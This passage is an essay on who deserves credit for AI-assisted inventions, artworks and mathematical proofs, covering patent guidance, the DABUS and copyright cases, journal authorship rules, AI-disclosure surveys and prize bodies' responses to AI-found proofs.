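In November 2025, under a new director, the Patent Office withdrew the 2024 guidance entirely. The replacement treats AI systems like laboratory equipment, software or research databases. They "may provide services and generate ideas, but they remain tools". The new guidance applies the *Pannu* test only between people. An AI system isn't a person and can't be a joint inventor, so when one person works with AI, the test doesn't apply and the only question is whether that person conceived the invention.

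Before the model replied, the chemist had a goal, which is not enough under the guidance. After reading the reply, she had the exact structure in mind and could have described it to any competent chemist. If that counts as conception, she is the inventor.

The 2025 guidance leans towards this reading by citing an 1853 Supreme Court decision on Samuel Morse's telegraph. The Court said it made no difference whether Morse got his information from books or from conversations with experts. But Morse used what he learned to develop a telegraph that none of those experts had given him, whereas the chemist got the whole molecule from the model. If a colleague had emailed her the same structure, the colleague would be the inventor.

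The table compares her case with three variations. The entries for 2025 are less certain because the new guidance did not include worked examples.

| What the chemist does | February 2024 guidance | November 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| States a goal and makes the model's molecule | Probably not an inventor | Unclear, since she may not have conceived it |
| Works out an important change to the model's molecule | Inventor of the changed version | Inventor if she had the complete idea of it |
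| Helps build a model for this problem, which then designs the molecule | Inventor | Doubtful, since she didn't know the structure |
| Thinks of the molecule and has the model predict its effects | Inventor | Inventor |

The 2025 test is harder to pass on paper but may be easier in practice. Someone working alone with AI must now have conceived the complete invention, whereas a significant contribution used to be enough. Examiners still presume that the person named on the form is the inventor, but the new guidance no longer tells them to look for claims to which no human contributed enough. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration rather than to new law, since both versions of the guidance rely on the same court decisions. They expect examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

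Between February 2024 and November 2025, the Patent Office went from accepting that AI models might do an inventor's work to comparing them with laboratory equipment. The models improved a great deal over the same period, so the change in the Office's position is not new evidence about AI.

### A patent with nobody to name

If the model is only a tool and the chemist didn't conceive the molecule, nobody did, including the engineers who trained the general-purpose model. In another of the 2024 examples, which The IPKat (2024) summarises, an engineer called Maverick oversees the AI system that people use to design a part for a remote-controlled car. He isn't an inventor because he knew nothing about the problem with the part.

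The patent lawyers Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, writing in the law review IDEA (2026), think this problem has already arisen. In one case they discuss, researchers used AI to generate nearly 30 million possible antibiotics and narrowed them down to 22 to make and test, including DN1, which was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had defined the problem and the criteria, but they didn't know DN1's structure until the AI produced it. Goldstein and Holman don't offer an opinion on who legally invented it, since they don't have all the facts.

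Another of Goldstein and Holman's cases is less convincing. An AI system ranked adalimumab first among approved drugs for Castleman's disease, a rare illness, and a patient who had not responded to other treatments went into long-term remission after taking it. They stress that there are about 24,000 approved drug products to choose from. But human researchers had separately identified a signalling protein, TNF, as a promising target, and adalimumab is a well-known TNF blocker. Someone who already knew of that target would have had only a handful of drugs to consider.

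Goldstein and Holman describe a legal trap for patents on inventions made with AI. Normally, an owner can save a patent that leaves out an inventor by adding the missing name. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026), a court held a patent invalid because nobody could find the missing inventor. With AI, the owner can identify the system but can't legally add it as an inventor. So if a court decides that the model's contribution left the human's conception incomplete, the owner can't save the patent.

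Their argument has a gap, though. The law treats conception as something that happens only in a human mind, so the model can't have conceived the molecule before the chemist did, and she may have been the first to conceive it. They themselves cite *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), in which nobody had yet conceived an active compound, and the inventor was the researcher who identified the active one among several candidates. If the chemist had tested 20 of the model's proposals and found the one that worked, she could say she had done the same.

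That argument is reasonable when finding the right molecule takes skill. But when the model gives only one answer and it works, whoever reads it first would be the inventor under that argument, even an intern who only opened the file. To avoid this result, a court would have to say either that the model's work counts against the chemist's claim to be the inventor or that the molecule has no inventor.

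Disputes over whether a human invented something are likely to arise long after the Patent Office has granted the patent. Westlaw's *When AI drives discovery* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a generic manufacturer attacks the patent on a company's approved drug, arguing that no human invented the compound and that the company misled the Patent Office. Competitors have a real incentive to make this kind of claim, since one who wins can sell the drug. In such a challenge, the company's prompts and logs could become the main evidence. This gives careful companies a reason to record what their chemists contributed, but it can discourage less careful ones from looking into it.

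Goldstein and Holman want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. They would replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the legal definition of an inventor and abolish the oath that inventors have to sign. Without these changes, they expect companies to keep more discoveries secret and invest less in drugs. They aren't neutral, since they work for a firm that obtains patents for clients, but the concern is serious because testing a drug is expensive whether a person or an AI designed it. Even without a patent, however, US law delays generic versions of a new active ingredient for about five years, regardless of who invented it.

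The 2024 guidance treated the lack of a human inventor as acceptable and even useful, because refusing a patent on an invention made without human ingenuity leaves everyone free to use it. The disagreement over refusing such patents is about what patents are for. Refusal makes sense if patents reward people for having ideas, but the source of the idea matters much less if they reward the costly work of turning it into a product.

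Either way, neither the chemist's name on a patent nor a ruling that there is no inventor would show where the molecule came from.

### The same facts in other countries

Thaler has also tried to have another of his programs, DABUS, named as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. An American appeals court refused in 2022 because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that normally means a human being. It said it wasn't deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI. The UK Supreme Court also refused in 2023, and added that owning DABUS didn't entitle Thaler to patents on what the program had produced.

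South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office registers applications without examining whether they deserve a patent, so the grant shows only that the form was complete. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in the same year, but five appeal judges reversed the decision in 2022. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2024 that the application had to name a human inventor, but that it could name Thaler and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

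Chinese courts have been more willing than the US Copyright Office to treat people who write prompts as authors. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a dispute over a picture of a young woman that a man named Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had chosen and ordered the prompts, adjusted the settings and revised the result. The court held that these choices reflected his own judgement, that the program was his tool and that he owned the copyright. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to pay him 500 yuan, or about $70. In 2025 another Chinese court refused to protect a picture of a butterfly-shaped chair because its maker couldn't show that he had made enough creative choices.

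Li worked in much the same way as Allen, but with fewer prompts. The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office largely agree about what an image generator does, but they disagree about whether choosing words and settings is close enough to choosing a picture.

When a computer generates a work without a human author, British law treats the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author and protects the work for 50 years. The rule, which dates from 1988, doesn't require that person to have created anything, and it doesn't specify whether the person is the user or the developer. In a 2006 case about a video game, a judge decided that the author of the pictures on the screen was the man who had designed the game's appearance and rules, rather than the player whose moves produced each picture. The British government consulted in 2024 on abolishing the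 rule.

Under South African copyright law, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements needed to create it. Coral Hart, who plans her romances and has AI draft them, may therefore be the legal author of the AI-drafted sentences there, even though they have no author under the US Copyright Office's approach.

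## How journals, mathematicians and prize bodies give credit

Journals make their own rules about who counts as the author of a paper, since no statute defines it. Since 2023, the leading journals have refused to list a language model as an author, whatever it contributed.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules thousands of journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, write the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. A model can arguably do the first two. The committee excludes chatbots because they can't be responsible for the "accuracy, integrity, and originality" of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers, gives much the same reason and adds that a program has no legal standing, so it can't declare a conflict of interest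 or manage a copyright agreement. Nature and Science have similar rules.

Journals don't always require human authors to be able to answer for a paper. When a researcher dies before her last paper is finished, she can no longer approve the text or answer for it, but her colleagues usually keep her name on it, with a note, because she did the work. Author lists therefore record who contributed as well as who is responsible. If authorship depends only on responsibility, the list is incomplete when a model had the main idea.

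Mathematicians have gone further. In June 2026 the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a workshop of about 60 researchers and policymakers. The declaration states that credit, as well as responsibility, belongs to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". The accountability argument supports assigning responsibility to humans, but not reserving all credit for them. Claude can't take the blame for an error, but it may still be true, and useful to know, that Claude proposed the length of Alpöge's chain of lifts. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers has questioned rules that reserve all credit for humans, though he also worries about the erosion of expertise.

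### Bylines that name a machine

Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring every paper to have an AI system as its first author. People could be co-authors, and AI systems also reviewed the submissions. The organisers asked how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing had come from AI. The answers are more informative than the bylines, because readers can't infer from a required first place whether the AI did most of the work.

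OpenAI's practice of signing papers with the company's name has the opposite fault. The byline works well for accountability, because a company can correct a paper and answer for it, but it gives almost no information about who contributed what. An anonymous researcher, writing in the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), objects that the practice hides where the Navier–Stokes strategy came from and what the staff and the AI agents each did.

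### What 152 papers disclosed

Authors who can't list a model as an author can still state what it did. To find out how many do, the mathematician Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University opened every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory posted to the preprint server arXiv from September 14 to 18, 2026. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) covers these 152 papers, by about 300 authors.

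| What the paper states | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 42 | 43 | 85 (56%) |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 (4%) |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 (5%) |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 (35%) |

De Bie thinks the last row probably understates actual use. If the statements are true, at least 35 percent of the papers used AI in the mathematics, and the share could be as high as 91 percent if all 85 papers without a statement did too. A missing statement is hard to interpret because hardly anyone declares that they used no AI. De Bie found that people sometimes need persuading that they should.

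He also emailed the authors individually and had received 33 replies when he wrote, some of them AI-generated. One author told him that AI had found a link between their own doctoral thesis and another of their papers. "We used AI for the mathematics" would be true of this case, but also of a paper in which a model had proved every theorem.

De Bie therefore asks authors to specify which model they used, for which theorem or lemma, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review. Guo, whose rule subtracts whatever standard AI tools can reproduce, also wants authors to disclose what they used AI for, but would normally leave the product's name out of the public statement. Some of De Bie's correspondents refuse to name their model. The omission matters little for dividing credit, since readers mainly need to know that a model found the key lemma. The name matters more to someone who wants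 to repeat the work or check for a conflict of interest. De Bie also wants authors to disclose any money or early access they got from AI companies.

Springer, one of the largest scientific publishers, has told the editors of a journal De Bie serves that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. The computer scientist William Kretschmer wants every journal and conference in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements. In *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), he describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50 percent more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were poor and relied heavily on AI, and half of those were easy to spot. One of the others got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty.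 Another team admitted that they had never read their own submission and would use the referees' comments to train the model that wrote it.

SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer says the rule was vague, authors who broke it rarely faced a penalty, and few of those who did disclose gave enough detail to be useful. Someone who submits a paper without reading it probably won't describe its origins carefully either, so a stricter form would do little without enforcement. Kretschmer presents disclosure as only part of the solution. His own statement is a good example of the detail he has in mind. For instance, he reports using GPT-5.6 Sol to remind him of words when he could recall only their definitions, roughly as the colleague at the conference did by offering "abstruse".

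Honest authors also have a reason to disclose as little as possible about their use of AI. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which reports AI-assisted proofs in the theory of Banach spaces, raises the same concern as Guo about rewarding people who hide their use of AI, and suggests that early-career researchers applying for jobs are especially likely to keep quiet. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, adds that publishers demand disclosure but rarely tell reviewers how to interpret it, so each reviewer decides privately how much to hold it against the author.

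Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) suggests that authors plainly acknowledge any use of AI, and add a separate, more careful statement about its intellectual contribution only if it made one. This would help someone who used a model to check references, but not someone whose model found the proof, because she would still have to write the statement that could lose her a job.

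### Prompting a proof and buying one

In a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, Giovanni Mongardi argues that disclosing the use of AI doesn't justify calling oneself an author. Everyone condemns a mathematician who buys a finished paper, even if she rewrites it and learns what is in it. Some people accept a mathematician who gives a known question to a language model, understands the answer and writes it up. Mongardi thinks it would be impossible to tell the two apart, and concludes that nobody can claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them.

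If Mongardi means that an outsider couldn't tell the prompter from someone who buys a proof, a complete log of the exchanges would often help. It would be more troubling if there were no difference between them. Both start with someone else's question, get the proof from elsewhere, study it and write it down. The buyer also deceives her readers, but the prompter can avoid that by disclosing what she did. She is then like a buyer who admits on the first page that she bought the proof, which is honest but doesn't mean she proved the theorem. Mongardi is right about this prompter, who is the author of the explanation but not of the result. His conclusion about "any result" goes too far, though, because Alpöge steered the search for six weeks, which a buyer of a finished paper doesn't do.

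András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks his colleagues worry too much about who makes a discovery. His essay *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) can be read as a reply to Mongardi, though he didn't write it as one. Mathematics, he argues, exists to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI but decline because they value the slow process of running experiments. He compares mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems to a coachman who insists, when the first cars appear, that the real point of travel is the scenery. He grants that people may still value a human proof as an achievement, much as they value handmade goods.

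This is a strong argument against banning AI, which Juhász opposes, but it doesn't answer Mongardi's point about authorship. If a hospital director bought a cure from an unknown chemist, the patients would benefit just as much, but the director wouldn't have discovered it. The public also has a practical interest in knowing who made a discovery, since universities and funders use past discoveries to decide whom to support next.

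### A proof without a prize so far

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. On December 4, two weeks after Alpöge released the proof, the institute responded in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and acknowledges that a computer has verified the proof, but it still expects an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It looks forward to celebrating the insights that come out of that journey.

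The institute notes that it wrote the prize rules when computers and formal verification were much less developed. But it holds that the principles behind them remain valid and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The Lean check settles correctness, but acceptance takes longer, and the institute defends taking its time over the evaluation. Its rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication and then win general acceptance over at least two years, and seventeen million lines of uncommented code are far from meeting that requirement.

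In its statement, the institute refers to its rules for assigning credit but doesn't say whether a proof found largely by AI is eligible to win, or whether Alpöge could receive the money for it. It credits him with announcing that a proof "had been found" and never mentions Claude. The wording is compatible with the tool, agent and joint views.

OpenAI has avoided the question for the Navier–Stokes problem by saying that it won't claim the prize, according to Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million dollar*. In its September announcement about the problem, the institute recalled a rule that could redirect the credit. It will consider whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution", and if so, it may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend that its author share the award. theHigherGeometer (2026),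 who posted the rule, imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had extended their method of using an outside force. That is speculation, but Buckmaster has said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The only Millennium Prize awarded before the AI proofs raised the same issue. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with a technique that Richard Hamilton had developed over two decades. In 2010 Perelman turned down the million-dollar prize, saying that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own.

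The rule about earlier insights will be harder to apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that an AI system produced and OpenAI released in October. If the proof depends crucially on that result, the institute will have to decide who counts as "the author of prior work" before deciding whether to include them.

### The people the model drew on

The people whose earlier work made a result possible can disappear from both the tool view and the agent view.

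Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematically well-defined theory. In their statement of November 25, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". They don't name the people concerned.

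The committee found a second problem that also affects who contributed what. A computer had verified OpenAI's formal proof, but the theorem the company offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission then passed. So although the model supplied the proof, the committee helped decide what a proof would have to establish.

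The usual way to credit someone else's idea is with a citation rather than co-authorship, but that requires someone to know where the idea came from. A mathematician who has used another's paper usually remembers reading it. A model can reproduce an idea from its training text without any record of the source, and its user may never have heard of the person who came up with the idea. Juhász points out that people do something similar when they forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover what they heard in it.

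An OpenAI paper settled a long-standing question about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. It proved that at least one group can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge until he read the proof as he would a colleague's. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that he and others found the proof had combined ideas already in the literature and was less novel than it had seemed. Combining ideas can still be creative in Boden's sense, but readers can't judge how creative this proof was until someone identifies the ideas it combined.

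The Leiden Declaration asks authors to make a special effort to find and credit the sources behind an AI-assisted result, and to state where they couldn't. Sophie Huiberts (2026) thinks OpenAI has ignored duties of this kind. She argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem must explain which steps required new ideas and which were already well known. She complains that the company has spread 372 results over 719 files without proper attribution.

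Volunteers are now doing some of this work. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite OpenAI's papers and complete their citations. Even at one day per result, a specialist would need about a year and a half of working days to trace the sources of all 372 results. Under present customs, the people who do this will get very little credit for restoring credit to others.

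### Less reward for being first

Terence Tao wants to change those customs. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have used solving problems as a convenient stand-in for everything else they value. This worked because people solving a hard problem also invented techniques, trained students in them and eventually wrote textbooks. AI can now produce a solution without the rest, so counting solutions has become a poor measure of progress.

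Tao divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and building it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two. He expects a backlog of proofs at the later stages, which still depend on referees and writers who get little credit. He therefore wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing and the slow work of fitting results into the theory. In a separate post, Tao (2026) proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce new mathematical insights rather than new solutions.

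Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, wants universities to reward novel "motivated explanations" much as they have rewarded new proofs (*If math is more than proof*, 2026). *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) recommends giving more weight to the people who choose the problems and run the system, and to those who digest and explain the solutions, than to the company that trained the model.

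The economist Robin Hanson also made a proposal of this kind, but withdrew it within hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that he realised mathematicians have well-developed ways of agreeing on whether a proof is good, but few ways of agreeing on anything else. Two experts who check a proof will nearly always reach the same verdict, but they may disagree completely about which of two explanations is more illuminating. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when they hire. Those methods can show whether a candidate understands a proof, but they are less useful for deciding whether her explanation has helped anyone else.

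AI may also take over much of the explaining. Tao describes a trial in which mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and experts judged four AI systems' answers for exposition as well as correctness. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave an answer that needed at most minor revisions. Tao expects further improvement but warns that a text can be too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step often leave signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can see from these where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

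Tao's rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert talk about it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still incomplete in late November. Mongardi's buyer might give an excellent talk, since she has studied the paper she bought, but to attribute the proof properly she would have to say where she got it. The audience could then thank her for explaining the proof without believing she had found it.
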